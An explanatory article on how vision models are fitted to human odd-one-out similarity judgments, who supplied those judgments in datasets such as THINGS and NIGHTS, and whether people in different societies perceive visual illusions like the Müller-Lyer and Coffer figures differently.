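# Whose perception? Cultural and individual differences and the choice of a human reference for AI models

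## What is a human reference, and how is a model fitted to one?

Researchers train some AI models, most of them vision models, to treat two things as alike when people do. To do this, they have people look at pictures and report which ones go together. Those people and their judgments are the model's *human reference*. A *human-aligned model* is one whose internal encoding researchers have adjusted to reproduce such judgments.

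People do not all judge alike, though. Asked to pick the odd one out from a cow, a chicken and a patch of grass, one participant might reject the grass because the other two are animals. Another might reject the chicken because cows eat grass. Psychologists call the first kind of grouping taxonomic and the second thematic. *Bridging cultural and cognitive perspectives on similarity reasoning*, by Carstensen, Saponaro and colleagues, opens with this example and both reasons. Neither answer is a mistake, so it is unclear which one a model should learn.

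### Representations and the odd-one-out task

A *similarity judgment* is a person's report of how alike two things are. A vision model gives no such reports, so researchers use its *representations*, the lists of numbers by which it encodes pictures. Each list often has several hundred numbers, and pictures that the model treats as alike have lists that are close together. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a space in which two sheep are close together while a sheep and a cake are far apart.

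Closeness needs a measure. The usual one is the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.

$$S_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j = \sum_k x_{ik}\,x_{jk}$$

A common variant, the cosine, divides the dot product by the lengths of both lists, so that only their direction matters. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, used the cosine to score networks without adjusting them first, because it nearly always matched human judgments at least as well as the dot product did.

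In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. This is equivalent to picking the most similar pair, which makes the task easy to apply to models. Researchers compute the similarity of each pair, find the most similar pair, and take the remaining item as the model's answer.

Researchers also commonly collect similarity judgments by having people rate pairs of items on a numerical scale, or arrange pictures on a screen so that the distances between them reflect how alike they are. Ratings only work if one person's 5 means the same as another person's 5. The odd-one-out task avoids that problem because nobody has to put a number on an impression. But a full set of odd-one-out judgments on 1,854 objects would take 1.06 billion trials, according to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*,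 so researchers collect a small fraction of them and use a fitted model to predict the rest.

### Fitting the model to the choices

Finding the largest similarity gives a flat verdict, and training needs something more gradual. So researchers turn the three similarities into probabilities with a function called the softmax. For items *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that the model keeps the pair *a*, *b* together, and so rejects the third item, is

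$$p(a,b) = \frac{\exp(S_{ab}/T)}{\exp(S_{ij}/T)+\exp(S_{ik}/T)+\exp(S_{jk}/T)}$$

*T* is a "temperature". Raising it pushes the three probabilities closer together; in what follows it is 1.

In a simplified version of the cow trial, each item has just two numbers, the first for how animal-like it is and the second for how strongly it is associated with grazing. (The numbers in real representations rarely have such clear meanings.) The cow is (2, 1), the chicken (1, 0) and the grass (0, 1). The similarity between the cow and the chicken is 2×1 + 1×0 = 2. It is 1 for the cow and the grass, and 0 for the chicken and the grass. The middle columns of the table show the softmax calculation for these similarities, and the last two show the results after doubling every item's grazing number.

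| Pair kept | Item rejected | Similarity | Probability | Similarity, grazing doubled | Probability, grazing doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow, chicken | grass | 2 | 66.5% | 2 | 11.7% |
| cow, grass | chicken | 1 | 24.5% | 4 | 86.7% |
| chicken, grass | cow | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 1.6% |

Training looks for numbers that make the human choices probable. The quantity it drives down, the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever pair each person kept:

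$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \log p(a_s,b_s)$$

With the original numbers, a participant who rejects the grass adds a penalty of 0.41 to the sum, and one who rejects the chicken adds 1.41. Doubling the grazing number changes these penalties to 2.14 and 0.14. Only a *dimension weight* has changed, which is how much one property counts when somebody judges similarity, but that is enough to switch the answer from the first participant's to the second's.

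The psychologist Amos Tversky objected in 1977 to treating similarity as geometry. He pointed out that human similarity judgments depend on context and are lopsided (A can be more like B than B is like A), whereas a dot product is the same in either direction. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites in response Robert Nosofsky's 1986 finding that geometric similarity can match human judgments very well if the dimension weights may change with the context. In a triplet, the third item supplies some of that context. Participants in *Core dimensions of human material perception* judged chrome to be like moonstone when the alternative was paper, and unlike it when the alternative was tin. A model with one fixed list of numbers per picture can't shift its weights in this way, so it learns something closer to an average over contexts.

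Lampinen and Greff explain that training a large model directly on the few thousand images in THINGS, a public dataset with millions of human odd-one-out choices, makes it fit those images too closely and forget much of what it could do before. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) instead froze a pretrained vision model and used the THINGS choices to learn only a transformation of its output, *x′* = *Wx* + *b*. A penalty term held *W* close to a uniform rescaling, to preserve which pictures the model already placed near each other. This "teacher" then labelled ten million new triplets of photographs, and the researchers trained other models, the "students", on those labels. The students' human reference is therefore indirect, since no person judged the ten million triplets.

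The 2025 work also changed the loss. The formula above treats every click as the right answer, whereas Muttenthaler's team used all the choices to estimate how likely people were to keep each of the three pairs, then trained the teacher to match those probabilities. When people would probably disagree about a triplet, the target spreads the probability over more than one pair.

### Scoring the fit

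The standard score is *odd-one-out accuracy*, the share of triplets on which the model's choice of odd item matches the person's. Guessing would score one third. Because people disagree with each other, a model can't be expected to score 100%. Researchers therefore compare its score with a *noise ceiling*, the best score any model could reach on a set of judgments, which they estimate from how consistent the judgments are.

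The usual way to estimate the ceiling is to compare each person's answer with the majority answer of everyone else. If ten people judge the cow trial, and seven reject the grass while three reject the chicken, the majority of the other nine rejects the grass no matter who is left out. Seven of the ten people match that majority, so agreement on this triplet is 70%. The ceiling is the average agreement over many triplets. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, put it at 67.8% for THINGS, from 30 people who all judged the same 1,000 triplets.

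A model can beat this figure if it is scored against the majority answer instead of individual answers. A model that rejects the grass matches only seven people in ten but agrees with the majority completely. In the 2025 study, on triplets drawn from broadly different categories, the aligned models predicted the typical participant better than participants predicted each other. Human agreement was 61.92%, and the models scored between 65.70% and 68.56% against the majority answer.

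The word "noise" may be misleading here. The three people who rejected the chicken might have clicked carelessly, or they might consistently group cows with grass. Either way, the calculation is the same and the ceiling falls by the same amount.

A good score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a flexible enough fit can make one model's choices resemble another's. Avitan and Golan fitted twenty vision models to 4.5 million human choices, then used each fitted model to generate artificial "human" data. They refitted all twenty models from scratch to each of these datasets and checked whether the model that had generated the data fit best. Even with millions of trials, it did so less than 80% of the time. Guessing would have picked it 5% of the time, so the method is informative, but the best-fitting model need not be the one whose representations are organized most like a person's.

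### Why match people at all?

The main hope is that a model with human-like representations will generalize as people do and learn the concept its makers intended rather than an accidental one. Muttenthaler and his co-authors found that one widely used vision model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the photographs shared textures, colours or backgrounds. If such a model is given a lizard as its only example of "animal", it has a good chance of learning a concept tied to plants instead. After alignment, the model represented lizards as more similar to other animals. In another example, from Lampinen and Greff, most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out, while most vision models pick the cat.

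Alignment seems to bring real practical gains. When models had to learn categories from a single labelled picture each, it improved 32 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset that Muttenthaler and colleagues tried. But more alignment is not always better. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, warn that optimizing for alignment alone can hurt performance, since the model may lose information that the triplet task doesn't require. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, describe a U-shaped result, in which models very close to human representations and models very far from them both learned well from few examples, while those in between did worse.

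The intended concept is hardly in dispute in the lizard example, but it is in the cow example, so "generalize as people do" has no single meaning there until somebody specifies which people. The 2025 study lists as a limitation that human representations may vary systematically across individuals and cultures.

### What people can differ about

Two people may click on different items because the picture looks different to them, as when one sees two lines as equal and the other sees one as longer. They may see a thing the same way but categorize it differently (for example, one calls a tomato a fruit and the other calls it a vegetable). Or they may agree on both appearance and category but differ over which similarities matter. The cow trial is of this last kind, since both participants know that chickens are animals and that cows eat grass. The loss function is computed only from the clicks,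 which don't show which kind of difference produced them.

Instructions can separate these to some extent. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, gave 695 students in Sydney triplets drawn from the same 190 objects. Some chose the two most similar in appearance, some the two most similar in concept, and some the two they would most likely find together. In one demonstration trial, a parrot and a chick matched by concept because both are birds, while the chick and a tractor were the two likely to be found together, on a farm. The team compared the picture-based judgments with brain recordings from other people who viewed the same objects. Appearance judgments began to predict the brain's response about 108 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and concept judgments only after 160 to 184 milliseconds.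 So appearance and concept seem to differ in more than wording. The found-together judgments predicted little that the others did not. The three instructions match the distinctions above only loosely, because the "concept" instruction asked about an object's use as well as its kind.

In the ordinary odd-one-out task, participants aren't told which kind of similarity to use, so they follow their intuition, and it matters a good deal where they come from. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called psychology's usual participants *WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). They cite a survey of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialized countries with 12% of the world's population. In their own review of comparative studies, on visual perception and categorization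 among other subjects, WEIRD people were often outliers. They still expect human minds to have a great deal in common, but argue that psychologists can't distinguish what is common to all people from what is local while nearly all the data come from one kind of society.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accepted the complaint about sampling but suggested, writing about economic games, that groups may answer differently because they interpret the situation differently, without any deep psychological difference. The same could easily happen when people are asked to pick the odd one out of a cow, a chicken and some grass, if people in one place think the question is about kinds and people in another think it is about which things go together. A model fitted to either group would still reproduce that group's answers.

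## Who supplied the judgments that models are fitted to?

Most human-aligned vision models are fitted to judgments from paid online workers, about whom researchers have published rather little. The largest collections come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Some smaller sets come from volunteers in psychology laboratories.

### THINGS

The THINGS researchers used a list of 1,854 object concepts, which they chose to represent American English. It includes animals, tools, foods, substances such as sand and body parts such as legs. For the odd-one-out task they used one photograph per concept, and 14,025 Mechanical Turk workers made about 5.5 million choices. The team discarded the 15% that came from workers who answered implausibly fast, answered too repetitively or gave more than three different ages. This left 4.70 million choices by 12,340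 workers.

After every 20 trials, workers could give their gender and ethnicity on a form. The team added a question about age only after the first 1.46 million choices, which is probably the main reason age is missing for 5,170 workers (42%). The others had a mean age of 36.7. The published figures for gender are 6,619 female, 4,400 male, 56 other and 1,065 not reported. These add up to 12,140, so 200 workers are missing from the count. Of those who gave a gender, 60% were female.

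*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* reports no ethnicity figures in its participant and procedure sections, although the form asked for ethnicity. Those sections also don't include the workers' country of residence or any rule about which countries they could take part from. The website and word list were American, but that doesn't establish where the workers lived. A question about country of residence on the same form would have provided this information.

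Workers earned ten cents for 20 choices. At the median pace of 2.8 seconds per choice, plus a half-second pause between trials, that comes to a little over $5 an hour. They could do as many sets of 20 as they liked, and they averaged about 380 choices each. The loss function gives every choice equal weight, regardless of who made it, so a worker who kept going for hours shaped the human reference far more than one who stopped after a minute.

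Hardly any triplet went to more than one worker, apart from about 3,000 that the team set aside to measure consistency. If a worker rejected the chicken in a trial like the one with the cow and the grass, there is usually no second answer to compare it with, so researchers can only estimate disagreement from all the choices together.

### NIGHTS, the data behind DreamSim

DreamSim is a model that scores how alike two images look. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) trained it on a dataset they named NIGHTS. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets of pictures, each triplet from a single category. Mechanical Turk workers saw one picture as the reference and chose which of the other two was more similar to it. In some trials, one of the two was a copy of the reference. The team discarded all answers from the roughly 20% of participants who got such a trial wrong.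 Workers earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work, or $10 an hour, and the similarity choices cost $4,779.64 in total.

Fu and colleagues do not report how many of these workers there were, or anything about who they were, including their gender, age, ethnicity or country.

However, they took the unusual step of dropping any triplet as soon as two valid votes conflicted during ten rounds of voting, because they wanted judgments that are automatic and shared by all observers. About a fifth of the triplets remained, 20,019 in all, with an average of seven unanimous votes each.

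This filter removes most triplets that divide people evenly, but it often keeps those on which a small minority disagrees. Suppose that 30% of possible raters would consistently choose a different picture from the rest. The chance that seven raters drawn at random all agree is then about 8%, so the filter will probably remove the triplet. If the minority is 10%, the chance rises to 48%, and the label of a triplet that survives is almost certainly the majority's. The labels include no judgments from people who don't use Mechanical Turk, so "shared by all observers" means shared by the six to ten workers who happened to see the triplet.

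The filter also makes DreamSim's score on NIGHTS higher than it would be on ordinary triplets, because it removed the hard cases from the test set as well as the training set. DreamSim matches 96.2% of the human choices in NIGHTS, up from 90.8% for the same combination of models before tuning. By comparison, no model could get much above two thirds on individual THINGS choices.

Other researchers have since reused the data. *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations* reports on four widely used vision models tuned on NIGHTS, so several models besides DreamSim are now fitted to the judgments of the same unidentified workers.

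### The people who tested the models

Researchers also need human judgments to check a model after training. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected two sets for AligNet, their method of training student models on a teacher's labels. They found the participants for both sets through Prolific, another website that recruits paid participants.

The team recruited 508 people for the larger set, Levels, and kept 473. Participants had to be 18 to 50 years old and fluent in English, with normal or corrected vision and no colour blindness. They received £7.70 for about 45 minutes, plus a bonus of £0.77. Five people judged each triplet, so the Levels data show where people disagreed, which the THINGS data mostly don't. The team excluded 19 people for getting more than a tenth of the catch trials wrong. Each catch trial showed two pictures of one category and one of another, and everyone in a pilot study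 had agreed on the answer. These trials detect careless clicking, but they could also exclude someone who sorts on an unusual principle.

The smaller set consists of ratings by 49 people, about whom the team reports only the platform.

The laboratory sets are much smaller still. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, for example, compares neural networks with the judgments of 16 volunteers on 92 pictures of objects. An ethics committee at Maastricht University in the Netherlands approved the experiment, but the participant section doesn't give the volunteers' nationality or where they lived.

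| Set of judgments | People kept | Gender | Age | Country of residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 12,340 | 6,619 female, 4,400 male, 56 other, 1,065 not reported | mean 36.7; missing for 5,170 | not reported |
| NIGHTS | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Levels | 473 | 202 female, 269 male, 2 diverse | mean 31.8 | not reported |
| AligNet rating check | 49 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
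| 92-object laboratory set | 16 | 12 female | mean 28 | not reported |

The last column, which matters most for differences between societies, is empty. Readers cannot tell from these papers whether the judgments come from one country or many.

### From 12,340 workers to ten million labels

AligNet shows how much one set of choices can influence models. Its teacher was SigLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Before adjustment, SigLIP picked the same odd item as the THINGS workers 44.2% of the time. After Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a transformation of its output to the workers' choices, it did so 61.7% of the time, against a noise ceiling they estimated at 66.7%.

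They then ran 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories, through the transformed teacher and used its outputs to group similar photographs into clusters. For each of the ten million triplets, they took two photographs from one cluster and one from another.

Students trained on randomly drawn triplets were consistently and substantially worse at learning a category from one example than those trained on triplets drawn using the clusters. But the clusters came from a teacher already fitted to THINGS, so the workers' choices influenced which triplets the students got as well as the labels. In a triplet of a cow, a chicken and a patch of grass, the cow and the chicken would most likely be the two from the same cluster. Grouping by kind was probably the expected answer in most of the ten million triplets.

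The students included image classifiers of three sizes and a model that writes captions. They learned to match the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

The researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher they had not fitted to THINGS to find out how much the human choices contributed. The table gives the share of THINGS choices that three of the students matched.

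| Student | Before training | Teacher without human choices | Teacher fitted to human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ViT-B) | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| Image and caption model (SigLIP ViT-B) | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |
| Model trained on images alone (DINOv2 ViT-B) | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |

The human choices account for about half of the classifier's improvement and for most or all of it in the other two models. The improvement also extended to judgments by other people. On two datasets in which participants arranged pictures on a screen, the correlation between the classifier's similarities and the participants' rose from 0.06 to 0.75 and from 0.05 to 0.66. On Levels triplets from broadly different categories, the aligned models' probabilities also tended to be more evenly spread when people took longer to answer. The correlation between spread and response time was about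 0.5, up from between roughly zero and 0.18 before alignment.

The human choices seem to matter less for practical tasks. Alignment raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs selected because models tend to get them wrong. But when models had to learn categories from a single example, most of the gain also appeared with the teacher that wasn't fitted to human choices. Fitting the teacher to people added a small but statistically significant improvement. So a large part of the practical benefit comes from learning from a strong teacher, and would presumably remain if the human reference changed.

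The 49 raters provided a more direct check. The team compared the aligned classifier with its control, the same classifier trained by the unfitted teacher. They kept the 200 pairs of pictures from the same ImageNet category on which the two models disagreed most, with one placing the pictures close together and the other far apart. The raters scored each pair from 1 to 5 for similarity of content. Their scores correlated at 0.641 with the aligned model's similarities and at −0.122 with the control's, which is not reliably different from zero. All 49 raters gave higher average scores to the pairs that the aligned model had placed closer together.

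That is an impressive result, but the test favoured the aligned model. Raters were told to ignore superficial visual features, and the control appeared to separate pictures by such features, such as whether a photograph was in colour or black and white. The pairs were also selected for extreme disagreement, so they probably exaggerate the gap between the models on ordinary pairs. The raters' agreement with each other is good evidence that the aligned model captures something many people share when they think about content, but it can't show how widely people share it, because there is no information about where the raters lived.

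Alignment also made the students' representations much more alike, although they had organized pictures in quite different ways before training. The team has released the ten million labels and the aligned models, so anyone can now train a model on this human reference without collecting new judgments. This makes the choice of people more important, because different models trained that way will tend to have the same quirks.

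### Where selection comes in

The people who answer are only one part of a human reference. Researchers also choose the concepts, the photographs and the wording of the question, and any of these can change the answers.

The list of concepts determines which comparisons people can make. An everyday object that has no common name in American English is unlikely to be on the THINGS list, so no worker can judge what it resembles. The THINGS researchers warn that the list may leave a bias in how often different kinds of object appear. Muttenthaler and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this matters. When they tested their models on similarity ratings within single categories, alignment helped for animals and automobiles but made no apparent difference for fruits, furniture or vegetables. They suspect this is because THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and automobiles.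 AligNet adds a second list, from ImageNet, which has many dog categories and no category for people.

The judgments also depend on the photographs. In the THINGS task, every choice about cows is a choice about the same picture of one cow, in whatever setting it was photographed. The instructions told workers to focus on the object, which should reduce the influence of the background, but one cow still can't represent all cows. Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, acknowledge that judgments on one image per concept may capture only part of the visual richness of a larger collection. They needed values for 8,740 pictures, so they trained a neural network to predict them from the existing judgments. This was sensible, but it means that a model supplied the values for most of the pictures.

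Researchers can also steer people towards one kind of similarity through their choice of pictures. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) describes Mechanical Turk judgments on patches of only 64 by 64 pixels, a size chosen partly to reduce the influence of a scene's meaning. NIGHTS does something similar by keeping all three pictures in the same category, which leaves people to compare things like pose, colour and layout. When Fu and colleagues tuned models on NIGHTS, the models matched the judgments on small patches better but the THINGS judgments worse, even though Mechanical Turk workers supplied the judgments for both NIGHTS and THINGS. Fu's team suggests that people making automatic judgments attend to visible differences more than to category. The choice of pictures could explain much of the result by itself, since people can't use category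 to tell apart three pictures that share one.

Most of the selection of participants happens before the researchers are involved. Participants must have an account on the right website, find the task and think the payment worth their time. Several teams have recruited from Mechanical Turk. *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (2020) also used its workers, who picked the two pictures most similar to a central one. Agreement between models fitted to such datasets is therefore weaker evidence of a universal human pattern than it would be if the workers came from separate populations. The researchers then add their own criteria. Levels, for example, required fluency in English, which is reasonable for a task with English instructions but excludes most of the world's population.

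The instructions for these tasks differed, which is easy to overlook because the tasks all seem to ask the same thing. The THINGS workers got no guidance about what makes something the odd one out. The Levels participants saw worked examples explaining that a choice could depend on meaning or on appearance. The 49 raters were told to disregard appearance. Kim and colleagues' experiment in Sydney suggests that such differences in wording affect people's judgments.

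Unlike THINGS, *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) names the property that people should compare, such as lighting, colour tone or the geometry of a scene. The workers, from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, could answer "can't tell" instead of choosing a picture, but the team discarded those votes. Naming the property should reduce disagreement among participants about what the question means. It also means that the researchers decide which similarities count, whereas the THINGS workers decided for themselves.

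## Do people in different societies see visual illusions differently?

If people everywhere saw pictures alike, it would matter less that nobody published where the THINGS and NIGHTS workers lived. Psychologists and anthropologists have been testing whether they do with visual illusions for more than a century. Unlike a trial such as the one with the cow and the grass, most illusions have a right answer. Researchers can check with a ruler whether two lines are equal, then measure how far each person's judgment is from the truth.

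### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The most famous example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889. It consists of two lines of equal length, one ending in ordinary arrowheads (↔) and the other in reversed arrowheads, whose fins spread out beyond the line (>–<). The line with the spreading fins looks longer to most people, even after they have measured both.

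A researcher can measure the illusion's strength by having people lengthen the line with ordinary arrowheads until the two lines look equal. If it has to be 120 millimetres long to match a line of 100 millimetres, the strength is 20%. The Society Pages (2011) reports about that figure for Americans, citing Henrich and colleagues.

The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers used this method in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, and published the results in 1901. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, describe his device as something like the lid of a box, with a part that people slid until the two lines looked equal. Each person did this ten times. Every Murray Islander he tested saw the illusion, but it was weaker among them than among English adults.

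### Segall's 1,878 participants

A much larger study, *The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception* (Segall, Campbell and Herskovits, 1966), made the illusion famous outside vision science. It covered 1,878 people in the United States and 14 other places, most of them in Africa. Fieldworkers collected the answers over six years. The samples ranged in size from 30 students at Northwestern University, near Chicago, to 344 Ankole people in East Africa.

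Segall's team used drawings instead of a sliding device. Each person saw 12 versions of the Müller-Lyer figure, in which the difference in length between the two lines varied, and pointed out the line that looked longer. The score was the number of answers that matched the illusion. To make the question easier to understand, the researchers printed the lines in a different colour from the fins and left a space between them. They also gave everyone a short comprehension test with more obvious differences in length.

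American and European samples gave significantly more illusion-driven answers than the other samples. Bender and Beller (2016), in *Current Perspectives on Cognitive Diversity*, note that the effect was strongest in the US participants and almost absent among the hunter-gatherers, who were 46 San people from southern Africa.

Segall and his co-authors explained the gap with the *carpentered-world hypothesis*, the claim that growing up among straight edges and right angles makes people prone to certain illusions. The psychologist Richard Gregory suggested how this might happen. The spreading fins resemble the far corner of a room, where the walls meet the ceiling and floor, while the ordinary arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building seen from outside. When two things make images of the same size in the eye, the more distant one must be larger, so the visual system makes the "far"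 line look longer. A person who grew up without many corners would never have learned to make this adjustment.

The team also tested the horizontal-vertical illusion, in which a vertical line looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length. The Western samples scored low on this illusion, and many of the others scored higher. The researchers had predicted that people on open plains would be the most susceptible, because they learn that a short vertical extent in the eye's image often represents a long stretch of ground. Segall and colleagues stressed this two-way pattern more than any other finding, I think because villagers who simply misunderstood the task would have no obvious reason to be less susceptible to one illusion and more susceptible to another.

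Later writers drew bolder conclusions than Segall's team had. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, took the data as evidence that in some cultures many adults don't see the illusion at all, and suggested that most people in human history probably didn't either. The illusion later became the leading example in Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan's argument about WEIRD samples. Segall's team had admitted that they couldn't explain each sample's exact position, and that the differences between age groups didn't support the hypothesis.

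### Does culture create the illusion?

Amir and Firestone argue that the illusion almost certainly doesn't come from visual experience peculiar to certain societies, whether of carpentry, perspective drawing or something else. Most of their evidence concerns where the illusion comes from, rather than the weaker claim that its strength varies between societies.

Some of the evidence comes from animals. Santacà and Agrillo trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the fish then saw two equal lines with Müller-Lyer arrowheads at the ends, they chose the one that looks longer to people. Other researchers have found the same bias in pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons.

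*Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, a preprint on Namibian villagers, objects that captive animals live in cages and tanks full of right angles. Amir and Firestone reply that the guppies grew up in a transparent tank with gravel and plants. From inside it, the fish could have seen inward corners but never outward ones, yet they misjudged both kinds of figure when each appeared beside a plain line. British pet dogs live among as many corners as their owners do, but researchers who tested them found no illusion.

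The evidence that fish share the illusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that it depends on carpentry, or on any human culture. This evidence is much less informative about the illusion's strength, because a bias that people share with fish could still grow or shrink during a human childhood. *Consistently Inconsistent Perceptual Illusions in Nonhuman Primates* also warns that individual animals differ, as individual people do.

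Another argument comes from Howe and Purves, who used a laser scanner to measure the distance to every point in pictures of grass, trees and gentle slopes. They looked for places where a Müller-Lyer figure would fit over the image and worked out the real length of whatever lay behind the central line. Whatever lay there was more likely to be long when the fins spread outwards than inwards. Pictures that included buildings and other human artefacts showed the same bias, and it was no stronger.

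So if people learn the illusion from their surroundings, they can learn it as well from hills and grass as from streets. Unlike the animal evidence, this also counts against the idea that carpentered surroundings make the illusion *stronger*. But it shows only that natural scenes contain the necessary information. Amir and Firestone don't claim that anyone learns the illusion this way, and they think evolution is at least as likely a source.

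The illusion also works without straight lines. It persists when semicircles replace the fins, when the whole figure is nine dots, and when faces looking towards or away from each other replace the arrowheads. These results are a problem only for theories based on corners. It would be useful to show the dot version to people for whom the original illusion seems weak. If both versions had a weak effect on them, carpentry would be the wrong explanation, but the difference between societies would still need explaining.

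People can feel the illusion by touch as well as see it. Suzuki and Arashida had blindfolded participants trace raised lines with a finger, and one line had to be 30% longer than the other before the two felt equal, compared with 28% for vision. People blind from birth feel the illusion about as strongly as sighted people do. Gregory's explanation depends on how solid corners project flat images into the eye, and touch involves no such projection.

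The most striking evidence comes from nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16, who had dense cataracts from birth. Gandhi and colleagues tested them soon after surgery, within hours of taking off their eyepatches. All nine chose the line with the spreading fins on every version of the figure. (Gregory had based his theory partly on a man who gained his sight after some fifty years and seemed largely immune to illusions, but that was a single case.)

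Henrich and co-authors objected in 2022 that the sample was tiny, the measure crude and the children's early vision uncertain. Amir and Firestone answer the objection about the sample well. If the children had been guessing, the chance of all nine answering in line with the illusion even once would have been 1 in 512. They also point out that being able to tell light from dark, as some of the children may have been, is very different from spending years looking at rooms. The objection to the measure is more important here. Picking the longer line shows that a child sees the illusion but not how strongly, so the result can't rule out that experience changes its strength later.

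### How good was the old fieldwork?

Amir and Firestone also question whether there was a real difference to explain. Rivers later tested several groups in southern India with a better instrument. Like the Murray Islanders, the Toda, who herded animals, saw a weaker illusion than the English did. But the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the jungle, saw the strongest illusion of all. In South Africa, a 1970 study found rural Xhosa people more susceptible than urban ones and no different from white South Africans. Both results are the reverse of what the carpentered-world hypothesis predicts.

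Segall's site descriptions also weaken the explanation that living among straight edges and right angles makes people more susceptible. Of the non-Western groups, only the Zulu and the San were recorded as living mainly in round or curved shelters, while the rest lived mostly in rectangular houses. The Bété of Ivory Coast had rectangular houses, doors and windows, yet were among the three least susceptible groups. Labourers at a gold mine near Johannesburg were also in the bottom three, although mines are full of rails and straight edges. Gregory wrote in 1965 that Zulus in round huts did not experience such illusions, but in Segall's data their susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer was slightly above average.

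The testing also had problems. Many fieldworkers worried that they didn't know exactly what their interpreters had told people. One admitted that after 10 or 20 respondents he expected certain answers and felt an impulse to make people reconsider if they gave another. Amir and Firestone treat this as bias in favour of the hypothesis. The impulse could just as easily have exaggerated whatever the first few people at a site said, which would also create false differences between sites.

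The researchers also excluded many participants, more than half in some samples. One reason for exclusion was choosing the illusion-driven answer every time, and this rule would have removed some of the people who saw the illusion most strongly. When everyone was included, the Zulu score moved closer to the Western scores.

Segall and colleagues say they repeated the analysis with all 1,878 people and got substantially identical results. This could be true even if individual groups changed rank, because the average gap between Western and non-Western samples may have remained. But the carpentered-world hypothesis depends on the order of the groups, which is the least reliable part of the data.

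I don't think the 1966 study can support the claim that whole societies are immune to the illusion, but that doesn't show that societies see it the same way. Köster, Itakura and colleagues (2018) used the adjustment method in *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures*. Children in Münster, Kyoto and a farming village in Cameroon altered one part of each figure until it seemed to match another. The figures were the Müller-Lyer, two versions of the Ebbinghaus illusion and the Sander parallelogram, in which equal diagonals look unequal.

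Averaged over the four illusions, the effect was 20.1% in the German children, 17.7% in the Japanese and 13.9% in the Cameroonian. The gap between the groups didn't vary reliably from one illusion to another. So the Cameroonian children saw the illusions, but apparently less strongly. But they were also less accurate when there was no misleading context, with settings off by 9.5%, compared with just over 5% for the children in the two cities. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the children handled the adjusting task, and we can't tell from this study how much.

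### Rectangles or circles?

Newer research has found much larger differences, in figures that nobody had compared in this way before. In the preprint *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested people from the US and UK, from a developing Namibian town and from rural Namibian villages. The villagers were Himba, semi-nomadic cattle herders who traditionally live in round huts.

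The most striking result came from the Coffer illusion, a black-and-white pattern named after the sunken panels in some ceilings. A viewer can see rows of rectangular panels in it, or circles between the panels. Both are in the image, so unlike the Müller-Lyer figure, it has no wrong answer. Of the US and UK participants, 97% saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of the Himba villagers saw only circles or saw them first.

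The researchers asked people what they saw and then whether they could see any other shapes. The breakdown of answers comes from blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025). The figures are rounded, and the one marked with an asterisk is the remainder after subtracting the others.

| Shapes reported | US and UK | Namibian town | Himba villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles only | 81% | about 1%* | under 2% |
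| Rectangles, then circles | about 17% | 13% | under 3% |
| Circles, then rectangles | 3% | 67% | 48% |
| Circles only | 0% | 19% | 48% |

The town sample fits the idea that surroundings matter, but the townspeople differed from the villagers more in their second answers than in their first. About 86% of the townspeople still saw circles first or saw nothing else, so their first impressions were much closer to the villagers' than to those of people in the US and UK. Nearly half of the villagers never reported rectangles, compared with a fifth of the townspeople. Perhaps town life makes the rectangles easier to find without making them the first thing people notice. But townspeople probably also differ from villagers in their schooling and their reasons for living in a town, and this kind of comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the buildings' shapes.

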